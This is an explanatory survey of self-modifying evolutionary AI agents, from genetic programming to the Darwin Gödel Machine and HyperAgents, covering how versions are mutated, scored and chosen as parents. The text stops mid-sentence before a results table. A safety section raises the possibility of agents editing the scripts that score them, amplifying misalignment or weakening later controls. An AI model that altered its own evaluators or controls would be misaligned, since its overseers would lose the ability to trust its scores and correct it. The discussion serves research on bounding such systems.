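# Self-modifying AI systems that evolve by mutation and promotion: how they work and how they are kept in check

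## What a self-modifying evolutionary system is

A self-modifying evolutionary system is an AI system that improves by making altered versions of itself, testing them, and building further versions from those that do well. Most current examples are agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal, such as fixing a bug. The model alone only turns text into more text, and the code, prompts and tools around it, called the harness, make it an agent. Since the harness is software, an agent that can write software can also rewrite its own harness.

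The idea of a self-modifying evolutionary system is decades older than language models. It combines work on programs that evolve with work on programs that modify themselves.

### Genetic programming

Genetic programming is a way of finding programs by evolving them. Alan Turing suggested something of the kind in 1950, Nichael Cramer published evolved programs in tree form in the 1980s, and John Koza's books established the field from 1992 onwards. The basic procedure has changed little, to judge by the short account in *Minimalist Genetic Programming* (2026). It starts with a population of randomly generated programs. A fitness function scores each program on how well it does the task. Selection then picks parents, and programs with higher scores are more likely to be picked. Mutation alters a random part of one parent, and recombination (also called crossover) swaps parts between two. Some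 of the resulting programs enter the next population, again based on their scores, and the process repeats until it meets a stopping condition.

Suppose the task is to find a formula that gives 0, 2, 6 and 12 when x is 0, 1, 2 and 3. The starting population might include x × x, which misses by 0, 1, 2 and 3, a total error of 6. It might also include x + 1, which misses by 1, 0, 3 and 8, a total of 12. A mutation that replaces the 1 in the second formula with x gives x + x, which lowers the error from 12 to 8. A crossover that instead replaces the 1 with x × x from the first formula gives x + x × x, which has no error. Nobody has to know the form of the answer in advance, as long as they can score wrong formulas.

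Here, a separate program mutates, scores and selects the formulas, which have no influence over it. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which mutation and recombination happen outside the evolving programs and the whole process runs inside a safe enclosure that altered code cannot reach beyond.

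### Evolving an output and evolving the system itself

Ordinary genetic programming evolves an output, and so does AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving algorithms with language models. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 108 methods, classes AlphaEvolve's search over candidate algorithms as task solving. The search may produce a much better algorithm without changing the system that runs it.

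Their notation makes the difference exact. Write A<sub>t</sub> for the agent at round t. Running it on a task produces an artifact z<sub>t</sub> (a patch, say), a record of actions τ<sub>t</sub>, and feedback f<sub>t</sub> such as test results. A system that evolves an output keeps revising z. A system that evolves itself passes the record and the feedback to an update procedure U, which proposes a new agent:

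Ã<sub>t+1</sub> = U(A<sub>t</sub>, τ<sub>t</sub>, f<sub>t</sub>)

If the proposal is accepted, A<sub>t+1</sub> = Ã<sub>t+1</sub>; if not, A<sub>t+1</sub> = A<sub>t</sub>. Zhou and colleagues also require that later work use the retained change and that a comparison with the old agent show a gain. A patch that passes its tests is evidence about only one task, so the general lesson the agent stored while writing it may still be wrong.

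A further step is to let U itself evolve. In genetic programming, the mutation operators are also code, so they can be mutated too. Abramsky and colleagues note that this can make the search more efficient, but that the outcome is generally unpredictable. To find out whether an altered operator is any good, one runs it and measures the resulting fitness.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces attempts to build such systems to EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program of the early 1980s, and to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 work on evolving the learning procedure along with the solutions. EURISKO stored its own problem-solving rules as objects that it could alter and test, but its success depended heavily on its user, who read the results and removed bad rules by hand. Schmidhuber later proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only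 after proving the rewrite beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system of the same name that uses test results instead of a proof.

Coding agents suit this purpose because changing an agent's code is a coding task. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at fixing other people's software also gets better at modifying itself. They tested part of this assumption by running the search with the original agent making all the changes. Early gains were similar but tapered off quickly, which suggests that improving the agent that makes the changes helped. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a preprint survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. They find no demonstration of unrestricted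 or reliably accelerating self-improvement, and they warn that repeated optimisation does not by itself amount to recursive improvement.

### One turn of the loop

The Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent had two tools, one for running shell commands and one for editing files. The editing tool could only show or replace a whole file. The search later produced agents that could view selected lines and replace a chosen string. This change is small enough to follow through one full cycle, with some details invented.

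The loop begins when the system picks a parent from its archive, a stored collection of accepted versions. At first the archive holds only the original agent, so that agent is the parent. Later it may hold dozens of versions, and the highest-scoring one is not always the best parent.

The system then makes a mutation, a change to its own code, prompts, settings or weights that produces a new version. In genetic programming this change is random, but here the parent bases it on evidence, such as the logs of its own benchmark attempts. It might find that it retyped a 900-line file to correct one line and lost a function, and so propose adding line-by-line viewing and string replacement. It then receives the proposal as an ordinary programming task on its own code, which it has to complete with the old editing tool. The result is a candidate, a new version that the system has not yet accepted.

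The candidate runs in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program from affecting its host machine. Zhang and colleagues sandboxed both the self-editing and the testing, and set a strict time limit on each run. Sandboxing makes sense even if nobody suspects anything worse than a bug, because an untested program that can run shell commands can do damage by accident.

An evaluator, which can be a test suite, a benchmark, a model acting as judge, or a person, then scores the candidate. For SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects, Zhang and colleagues first gave each new agent ten tasks to check that it could still edit code, and then 50 more if it passed. This procedure doesn't test the new editing tool separately. It measures only whether the agent with the tool fixes more bugs, and three extra successes out of 60 could be due to the tool or to luck.

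Promotion is the decision to make a candidate the current version or a parent of later versions. One natural rule compares the candidate (the challenger) with the current version (the champion) and keeps the better one. The Darwin Gödel Machine is more permissive and adds a candidate to its archive if the candidate compiles and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The system also records the version's lineage, which is the chain of ancestors and changes that led to it. For the editing tool, the record lists the parent, the lines of code that changed, and the scores before and after. Someone can later use it to find which change introduced a fault and restore a version from before that change.

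The difference from ordinary genetic programming begins to matter when the loop starts again. If the new agent becomes a parent, it uses the new editing tool to make its next change to itself. A good tool makes later mutations easier. But the replace command might have a flaw that the benchmark tasks never exposed, such as changing every matching string in a file when it should change only one. The next time the agent edits its own code, this flaw could damage parts of the agent that had nothing to do with editing. Zhang and colleagues saw the general effect when they removed the archive and always built on the latest working version. A poor self-modification then made later improvements harder.

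### What can change

An editing tool is one of several parts that can be changed. The table lists the parts that published systems alter or could alter, with an example of each change for the same coding agent.

| Part | What it is | A possible mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Standing instructions to the model | "View only the relevant lines before an edit" |
| Memory | Notes from earlier tasks | A reminder that one project's tests need a special setting |
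| Tools | Operations that the model can call | String replacement instead of whole-file replacement |
| Workflow | The order of steps and the division of work | Several attempts at each bug, then a model call to pick the best |
| Core code | The program that calls the model, assembles its context and runs its tools | A new routine for trimming long histories |
| Hyperparameters | Numerical settings | Five attempts per bug instead of three |
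| Model weights | The numbers inside the language model, which training sets | Further training on the agent's own successful repairs |

The main division is between the last row, which covers changes to the model's weights, and the rows above it. Ren and colleagues describe an agent as the model's weights plus everything around them, and observe that changes to the surroundings are typically faster and easier to reverse. Changes to weights take more computation and affect the model's behavior globally. Zhou and colleagues describe a gradient instead, in which deeper changes can influence more decisions and are harder to trace or undo. For example, a bad habit learned in training can't be removed by deleting a file, as a bad editing tool can, because it is spread through billions of weights.

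Most published systems of 2025 and 2026 leave the weights frozen. In Zhou and colleagues' catalogue, 17 of the 25 methods from 2025 and 69 of the 75 from 2026 mainly change something other than the weights. Of those 69, 37 change what the catalogue calls assets (memory, skills, tools and context) and 32 change the architecture of the harness. The catalogue is hand-picked, covers only coding agents, and counts each method once under its main target, so the figures show where researchers put their effort but are weak evidence of what works best. One reason for the pattern is that training takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues allow in principle for agents that retrain their own model, but left this out for that reason and because it would have complicated the experiment.

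Freezing a model's weights does not guarantee that an agent will keep using that model. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains its own harness while in use. The paper points out that such an agent may select a different model through a provider's interface. The new model could behave quite differently from the old one without anyone having trained anything.

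Systems also differ in how much of the harness they let the agent change. Razzhigaev and colleagues compare seven systems on this. Voyager, an earlier agent that accumulates reusable skills, changes its prompts and tools but nothing deeper. Only the Darwin Gödel Machine and Ouroboros get a full mark for core code, meaning that the agent can rewrite the implementation that runs its later tasks. The researchers' choice of columns favours their own system, but the distinction is real.

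### An unsettled vocabulary

Researchers came to this subject from several backgrounds, so their terms differ, most of all for the unit of progress. In genetic programming, the unit is a generation, which is one turnover of the population. Zhang and colleagues count iterations, each of which produces one new agent, and ran 80. Zhou and colleagues count adaptation rounds, several of which can fall within a single task. In Ouroboros, the unit is an evolution cycle, a self-improvement task whose completion can schedule the next.

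An epoch is a period of the search between two checkpoints, and promotions of a specified kind happen only at those checkpoints. One epoch can contain many iterations. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), the system evolves its evaluators as well as its agents, and the evaluators that guide the search stay fixed during each epoch. In neural network training, "epoch" instead means one pass through the training data.

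"Promotion" covers events with very different consequences. In Ouroboros, an accepted change passes review, enters the code repository as a commit, and becomes part of the program that runs the agent's later work. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an accepted agent joins the archive and may later become a parent, but Zhang and colleagues did not deploy any of their agents in real development work. Iacob and colleagues use the word for evaluators, when a challenger becomes the one that scores the others. All of these can reasonably be called promotion because each gives a version influence over what comes next, but putting code into live use has immediate effects that adding an agent to an archive does not.

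Even the use of "harness" varies. Ren and colleagues prefer "scaffold" for the structure around the model. Iacob and colleagues also use "harness" for the apparatus that scores agents and runs the search, which is the part of their system that does not evolve.

### What keeps the loop within bounds

Software engineers have long avoided self-modifying code because, as Abramsky and colleagues put it, they cannot control it, predict its behaviour or analyse it in advance. Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated organisms out of code, want it for the same reasons. A self-modifying agent that does useful work has to find improvements that nobody planned while staying under control.

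The safety question is how to keep such a loop bounded when the system can change the part of itself that makes the changes. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in their agents, but they warn that if a benchmark fails to capture properties such as safety and robustness, the loop could amplify misalignment (behaviour at odds with what people intended) over successive generations. Razzhigaev and colleagues think the process that improves an agent's competence could also expand its autonomy or weaken later controls.

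Each of these systems has parts that the agent cannot change, but those parts vary by system. The Darwin Gödel Machine fixes the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets evaluators evolve but fixes the machinery that runs the scoring. Ouroboros can permit edits even to its own governance files, subject to review, but keeps its stop command and spending limit outside the agent. The choice of what to fix matters because an editing tool that can replace a string in the agent's own code can do the same in the script that scores the agent, unless something the agent cannot edit blocks the write.

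## How new versions are proposed

Selection can only keep what mutation produces, so much depends on how candidates are generated. Genetic programming makes random changes to existing programs. The formula x + x from the earlier example misses the targets 0, 2, 6 and 12 by a total of 8. If programs may use +, − and ×, and the values x and 1, there are four ways to change a single symbol. Replacing + with × gives x × x and lowers the error to 6. Replacing either x with 1 raises the error to 12, and replacing + with − raises it to 20. Three of the four changes make the formula worse, but all four leave a formula that runs. Genetic programming usually stores a program as a tree, with each operation above its inputs, and swaps whole branches so that the result stays well formed.

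Random changes break an agent's harness more easily than they break a formula. A function in the harness takes certain arguments and uses names defined in other files, so a random replacement will usually produce a program that crashes. Genetic programming can work despite many failures because scoring a formula takes almost no time, but running a coding agent on dozens of bugs is slow and costs money.

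Recent systems therefore use a language model as the mutation operator, the procedure that turns a parent into a changed copy. The model reads the existing code, along with any evidence it has about what went wrong, and writes a change meant to fit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces notes that one agent kept while evolving a program to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. Version 64 was right 61% of the time. Two versions later, accuracy had dropped to 52%, and the program was predicting acceptance for 94% of papers. The agent noted that the previous change had over-corrected, and rewrote the prompt with specific grounds for rejection and numerical thresholds. Its diagnosis was still a guess that the loop had to test, but random edits to the prompt would be very unlikely to produce a similar revision.

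Crossover changes in a similar way. *GEAR* (Jeddi, Le and colleagues, 2026) evolves a script that trains a small language model. For a crossover, its agent starts from one version's code and adds a single coherent idea from another, whereas genetic programming swaps arbitrary branches.

### AlphaEvolve: a fixed improver

AlphaEvolve uses the language-model operator in its simplest arrangement. The user supplies a complete program, which can be very crude, and a function that scores it (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). Comments in the code mark the blocks that the system may change, and the rest stays as the user wrote it.

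At each step the system draws a parent and several other programs from its database and puts them in a prompt, along with their scores and instructions on how to format a change. The user can add background such as equations or research papers. The model replies with one or more edits, each giving an exact piece of the current code and the text to replace it. For very short programs, it can rewrite the whole block instead. Ordinary code then applies the changes, runs the scoring function and stores the result.

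Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with an image classifier that is right 86.2% of the time. The problems given in the model's reply are that the network is too small and might overfit. The proposed edits are six processing blocks instead of three and a training method that penalises large weights. Both edits are scored together as a single candidate, so the score can't show which of them helped.

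FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, evolved one function of 10 to 20 lines and used millions of model samples. AlphaEvolve evolves files of up to hundreds of lines with thousands of samples. It also uses stronger models and much more detailed prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 1969 method in this setting.

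None of this makes AlphaEvolve better at proposing changes, because the evolved programs do not become part of the language model or the evaluator, the two components that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes. A partial exception is an optional setting that lets the model suggest instructions for its own prompts, which the system evolves in a separate database. AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of its underlying language model, but this speedup can improve its proposals only if the model is trained again.

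### What language models change

Edits made with a clear purpose can still be wasted. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs from four systems broadly similar to AlphaEvolve. Each run took 100 search steps, and the runs covered 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming. A language model sorted every edit into one or more of nine types, such as bug fixes, tuning of numerical constants and changes to the program's architecture. A person labelled 200 of the edits without seeing the model's answers, and their labels matched the model's exactly in 74.5% of cases.

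Tuning constants was the most common type of edit, but the edits most likely to raise the score were those that brought in an outside library, made the program more efficient or changed its architecture. Outside libraries were the only type on which the model and the person did not agree well, so the evidence is firmer for the other two.

The runs also repeated earlier work. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines that the same run had deleted. The best program at the end of a run was typically only a few changes away from the starting program (a median of six in mathematics and four in competitive programming), so most of the 100 steps did not lead to it. Pelleriti and colleagues studied systems that evolve an output, and an agent that edits itself may behave differently. Still, the repetition suggests that a better improver would remember what it has already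 tried.

### Improvers that change themselves

Promptbreeder, which Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets the instructions for making changes evolve. Each member of its population pairs a task prompt, such as advice on solving arithmetic problems, with a mutation prompt, which is an instruction for rewriting task prompts. A language model receives both and returns a new task prompt, which the system scores on a batch of training questions. At other times the model receives the mutation prompt with a request to improve it, and returns a new one. A mutation prompt survives if the task prompts it helps produce score well, but it is not scored directly. Only the task prompts and mutation prompts can change. The request to improve a mutation prompt and the code that runs the loop stay fixed.

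STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer of Eric Zelikman and colleagues (also 2023), did something similar with code. It starts from an improver, a short program that takes in three things: some code, a function that scores that code, and access to a language model. The improver asks the model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Because the improver is itself code, it can serve as its own input. Write I<sub>t</sub> for the improver after t rounds, M for the language model, and û for a score of how well an improver does its job. Each round then computes

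I<sub>t</sub> = I<sub>t−1</sub>(û, I<sub>t−1</sub>, M)

STOP calculates û by running the improver on a set of other tasks and averaging the scores of the programs it returns, so an improver can't get a high score just by looking sophisticated. Any part of the improver can change, including how many versions it requests and how it searches among them, but M and û stay fixed. The result is a new improver, which people can apply to other programs.

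SICA, the self-improving coding agent of Maxime Robeyns and colleagues (2025), edits itself instead of relying on a separate improver. The best version so far receives its own codebase and the benchmark results of earlier versions, picks something to improve and writes the change. It may edit its prompts, its tools and the code that organises them. The edited agent is a new version, which can then do the next round of editing.

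An agent that gets better at a task other than coding does not necessarily get better at improving itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that evolving to write better poetry would not make an agent better at editing its own code. They also find that one part of the Darwin Gödel Machine is fixed. A routine written by its designers reads the benchmark results and the agent's code, then issues an instruction about what to improve. The agent can rewrite the code that carries out the instruction, but not the routine that issues it.

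HyperAgents makes that step editable too. A hyperagent is one program with two parts: a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies the program. The first meta agent gets the locations of the code and earlier evaluation results, and the number of rounds left. It is told simply to modify any part of the codebase. It may change the prompts, tools, memory, error handling and control flow of both the task agent and itself. The output is a complete new hyperagent. If the system picks it as a parent, its meta agent makes the next change. The language model, the tasks and the evaluator are outside the editable program. In the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents is too.

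Some of the hyperagents gave themselves a permanent memory and a tool for tracking scores across versions. To test whether such changes made them better at producing improvements, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for simulated robots, and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent, the part that proposes changes, and gave it 50 rounds to produce better graders. The original meta agent's score stayed at 0 in the median run, while the evolved ones reached 0.630. Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent, since transferring it alone gave a gain of 0.620, compared with 0.100 for transferring only the task agent.

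The advantage shrank when the systems could keep modifying their meta agents. After 200 rounds, runs that began with an evolved hyperagent scored 0.640 and runs that began from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. This looks more like a head start than accelerating improvement, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues do not claim to have shown acceleration.

### How much should be editable

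The same experiments include a version in which the original meta agent makes every change. It can rewrite anything in its descendants, but their meta agents are never used. After 100 rounds, this version scored 0 on reviewing papers and 0.213 on robot rewards, against 0.710 and 0.372 for the full system (all medians of five runs). The first agent scored 0 on reviewing papers only because its answers weren't in the required format, so the gap on that task exaggerates the difference in ability. Even so, the original meta agent typically failed to fix this problem in 100 attempts.

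People can also fix a poor improver by hand. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues rewrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's instruction routine for the new tasks, the system scored 0.590 and 0.348, and the remaining gap to HyperAgents was not statistically significant. On coding, for which the original routine was designed, the two systems made similar gains. Making the improver editable therefore mainly saved people the work of adapting it to each task.

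Jeddi and colleagues compared three ways of setting the policy that decides which scripts to build on, when to combine two, and which to keep. The first described the policy in the agent's prompt, the second put it in fixed code, and the third put it in code the agent could rewrite. The third pulled ahead at around experiment 25 and had the best results after 100 experiments, while the first two had similar results. This supports letting the agent edit more of the system, though the comparison covers only one training task.

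The strongest evidence on the other side comes from an agent that could edit every file of its harness. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an existing self-improvement system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, on a benchmark of security flaws in web software. It produced 69 variants, ten of which contained no change. Fifty of the other 59 changed the tools folder, and most of those added wrappers, small programs that call another program, for tasks like scanning a network or testing a website. The agent could already run the underlying programs from its command line. The wrappers locked in options that the agent might have needed to vary, and when a wrapper failed, the agent could no longer see the exact command behind the failure.

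Only 14 variants changed the agent's main loop or its supporting code, and the search tested just two of them. The run therefore shows what the model tended to propose, but not whether deeper changes would have worked. The evidence also comes from one run with one model, using a rival system originally built for coding that Fan and colleagues had adapted as a baseline. They halved the time allowed for each self-modification, which may have favoured small additions.

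New tools sometimes help. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained from a better editing tool, and Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, relay a report of an agent that wrote its own tools for a series of similar spreadsheets. The tools cut the calls in the first task from 13 to 3 but made it slower, and savings in time and tokens (the units of text that a model processes) appeared from the second task on. The report's two sets of cost figures don't agree, so the size of the saving is uncertain. Unlike the security wrappers, the tools in both cases did something that the agent would otherwise have done badly or many times over.

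Changes are easier to check when the system can modify only a narrow area. If it can replace only one component, and the component's inputs and outputs must keep the same form, developers can test that component separately and swap it out if it fails. Wei and colleagues warn that this protection is incomplete, because a component's output can keep the right form but get worse. For instance, a routine for shortening long histories might return text of the right length but drop the error message that the next step needs. Changes to the main loop are harder to check because they can alter what every other component receives, so developers have to test the whole agent.

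If only a narrow area can change, somebody has to choose it before knowing where the useful changes are. AlphaEvolve's users make this choice for each problem, and Novikov and colleagues find that the best thing to evolve varies. They suspect that a program that builds the answer directly suits highly symmetric problems, while one that searches for the answer suits the others. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues credit memory and score tracking for much of the improvement in their meta agents, and limiting changes to the agent's tools would have ruled out both. Their system lets the whole agent change, which keeps such additions possible but leaves a lot to check. A new hyperagent can differ from its parent in any file, and it joins the archive as long as it compiles, whatever its score.

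## How the system chooses which version to build on

Adding versions to the archive regardless of score makes sense only if low-scoring versions can turn out to be useful. The system could do without an archive by always editing its latest version or always editing the best one so far. These rules are simpler, but the system tends to get stuck under either one.

A system that always edits its latest version passes every mistake on to the next one. In the earlier example, the next version has to use the faulty string-replacement command to repair that same command. If the repair goes wrong, the version after that starts out even worse, and the system no longer has the older version that could have fixed the command easily.

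Editing only the best version avoids this, because a version that scores worse than its parent is never edited further. SICA, the self-improving coding agent described earlier, works this way. But some improvements take two steps, and the first one lowers the score. For example, an agent might solve 30% of its tasks, while one of its children has string replacement but handles errors badly, and solves 27%. A grandchild with proper error handling would solve 38%, but the system never produces it because it keeps editing the 30% agent. That agent is a local optimum, meaning that all the versions one step away are worse, even though better ones exist further off.

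With an archive, a bad edit wastes one attempt, and the older versions remain available as parents. A version that scores below its parent can still have descendants, and researchers call it a stepping stone if a better version later descends from it. The archive may hold dozens of versions when the budget allows only a few dozen more edits, so the system needs a rule for choosing which versions to edit.

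### The Darwin Gödel Machine's algorithm

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one agent, tests it and stores it in the archive with its score. It then repeats five steps:

1. Draw parents from the archive at random, with chances that depend on each version's score and number of children.
2. Look for a weakness. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed, and describes one general improvement.
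3. Have the parent make that improvement to a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. Test the child on the benchmark.
5. Add the child and its score to the archive if it compiles and can still edit code. Otherwise, discard it.

In step 2, o1 also receives the benchmark's hidden tests, which are withheld from the agent while it solves a task, so o1 could in principle suggest changes that help only with those tests. Its instructions rule out improvements specific to one project. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no sign that the agents had memorised hidden tests.

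Step 5 does not compare the child with its parent, so the child's score matters only in step 1, where it affects how often the system picks the child as a parent.

The rule for step 1 takes its inspiration from Go-Explore, a 2019 method by Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues that stores promising situations and returns to them to explore further. Write α<sub>i</sub> for the share of tasks that version i solves and n<sub>i</sub> for the number of its children that can edit code. The version's weight is

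w<sub>i</sub> = s<sub>i</sub> × h<sub>i</sub>

where

s<sub>i</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(α<sub>i</sub> − 0.5)</sup>) and h<sub>i</sub> = 1 / (1 + n<sub>i</sub>).

The chance of drawing version i is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The term s rises with the score, most steeply around 50%, and h falls with each working child. Here is the calculation for an archive that holds just two agents:

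| Score | Working children | s | h | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 27% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 73% |

The weaker agent is nearly three times as likely to become the next parent. If neither agent had children, the stronger one would be favored 65% to 35%, but a single working child would lower its weight to 0.250, below the weaker agent's 0.269. A very low score is harder to offset. An agent that solves 20% of its tasks, as the original one did on SWE-bench, has an s of only 0.047. It can still become a parent, as can every other version in the archive without a perfect score.

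Broken children do not count towards n, so a version whose children all fail the editing check keeps its full bonus, and the system can continue trying to build on it.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on SWE-bench and 80 on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in six languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks (the ten-task editing check and the 50 that follow it) cost about $350, so they tested an agent on another 140 only if it solved over 40% of the 60 and ranked in the archive's top two. All 200 tasks come from three Python projects, about three quarters of them from the web framework Django.

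In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code and so joined the archive. The best of them solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0% for the original agent. OpenHands, then the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had checked, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks.

On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The search picked the winner partly for its results on those 50 tasks, which probably explains its higher score on them.

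To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of it with one part changed:

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best version | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

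Always editing the latest version lost nearly all of the gain. Always editing the best version kept about two thirds of it on both benchmarks, so this simple rule does quite well, and the argument for choosing parents from the whole archive depends on the remaining third. Having the original agent make every change also lost about a third of the gain, but that result measures the effect of self-improvement rather than the choice of parent.

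These comparisons are not entirely even, because on SWE-bench the run without an archive and the run without self-improvement each cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full system. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the other versions vary by a similar amount, chance alone is unlikely to explain an eight-point gap.

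The history of the best SWE-bench agent shows how keeping weaker versions in the archive can help. Twice in its lineage, at iterations 4 and 56, a new version scored lower than its parent, but the search continued from it and eventually produced an agent that beat all its predecessors. A system that edited only its best version would not have built on either. One change in this lineage added a check of the agent's patch before submission. If the patch is empty or alters only test files, the agent starts again, up to three attempts in total.

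Zhang and colleagues also tried the winning agents with other models. The SWE-bench agent had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the original agent solved 19.0% of the 200 tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, they solved 23.0% and 33.0%. On Polyglot, which was not used in its evolution, the evolved agent solved 28.9% of tasks, compared with 14.2% for the original.

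The agent that evolved on Polyglot, using o3-mini, transferred less well. It scored only 1.3 points higher than the original agent when both ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (33.3% against 32.0%), and 1.2 points higher on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench it solved 24.5%, against 20.0% for the original. Zhang and colleagues take the transfer results as evidence of general improvement. That fits the agent that evolved on SWE-bench, but much of the Polyglot agent's gain seems to have been specific to o3-mini.

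These SWE-bench figures all come from SWE-bench Verified, a subset from which people had removed unsolvable tasks. OpenAI released the subset in 2024 and withdrew it as a measure of frontier coding ability in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI's audit found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems, and that many of the problems models often failed had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. These flaws cast more doubt on the headline scores than on the comparisons between parent rules, because every agent in those comparisons used the same model and faced the same tests.

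### The Huxley-Gödel Machine: judging a version by its descendants

The Darwin rule uses a version's score to predict how good its descendants will be. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that the score is a poor predictor. It measures how well an agent currently fixes other people's bugs, but a good parent leads to better agents, perhaps several generations later, and an agent with a middling score can do that.

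They borrow a term from biology, where a clade is an ancestor together with all of its descendants. The clade metaproductivity (CMP) of a version is the expected quality of the best agent that its clade will contain when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)]

Here a′ ranges over version a and all the descendants it will have by the end, U is the share of tasks that an agent solves, and E is the average over the ways in which the search might continue. Nobody can know this value halfway through a search. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate it from the tests run so far, by pooling the results of the whole clade:

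estimated CMP(a) = tasks passed in the clade / tasks attempted in the clade

This example uses a small tree with invented results. The original agent R has two children, A and B. A has two children, A1 and A2. B has one child, B1, which has one child, B2.

| Version | Own results | Own rate | Clade's results | Estimated CMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 8 of 20 | 40% | 72 of 150 | 48% |
| A | 10 of 20 | 50% | 18 of 50 | 36% |
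| A1 | 6 of 20 | 30% | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| A2 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| B | 8 of 20 | 40% | 46 of 80 | 57.5% |
| B1 | 12 of 20 | 60% | 38 of 60 | 63% |
| B2 | 26 of 40 | 65% | 26 of 40 | 65% |

A has a higher score than B, and the Darwin formula gives it a higher weight as a parent, 0.167 compared with 0.134 for B. The pooled rates put B well ahead because they take into account that both of A's children are worse than A, while B's line has improved twice.

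The pooled rate is an average, but CMP is defined by the best version in the clade. A clade with one excellent version and several bad ones would therefore get a middling estimate. To reduce this problem, the Huxley-Gödel Machine tests versions that do well more often, so their results count for more in the average. In the example, B2 has had twice as many tests as B, which raises B's estimate.

The system chooses which version to edit by Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between options whose quality is uncertain. For each version, it draws a random number from a Beta distribution, which here describes the plausible success rates for the clade, and it edits the version with the highest draw. It doesn't always edit the version with the highest estimate, because an estimate from ten tests could easily be wrong. The distribution's two parameters are τ(1 + passes) and τ(1 + failures).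 With few tests the distribution is wide, so a little-tested version sometimes gets the highest draw and is edited. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It starts at 1 and grows, which narrows the distributions, so the system increasingly favours versions with high estimates. In the example, the system would mostly edit B1 or B2, and early in the search A's draw would beat B's only about one time in a hundred.

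The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates testing from editing. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent immediately, and continues even if the agent fails the first nine tasks after the editing check. The Huxley-Gödel Machine runs one test at a time and can switch to another agent after each. It creates a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents in the tree. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800. If each agent took 60 tests, 800 tests would cover only about 13 agents.

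### How much better the pooled rule is

Wang and colleagues first checked how well each system's measure predicts the success of a version's descendants. Using finished search trees, they calculated the correlation between that measure and the score of each version's best descendant. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.29 for a version's own score in the Darwin system, 0.44 for its own score in SICA, and 0.78 for the pooled estimate. On Polyglot, the figures were 0.38, 0.27 and 0.63. To avoid circularity, they excluded the version's own results and the branch containing its best descendant from the pooled estimate.

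These correlations give more weight to versions with more tests. If every version counts equally, the pooled estimate's lead shrinks on SWE-bench, to 0.51 against 0.41 and 0.44, but grows on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues also appear to have checked each measure on the tree its own system produced, so differences between the trees may explain part of the gap. The claim that a version's own score is a weak guide has better support than any exact figure for how much pooling helps.

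They then ran all three systems from the same starting agent, with the same models and a budget of 800 tests each:

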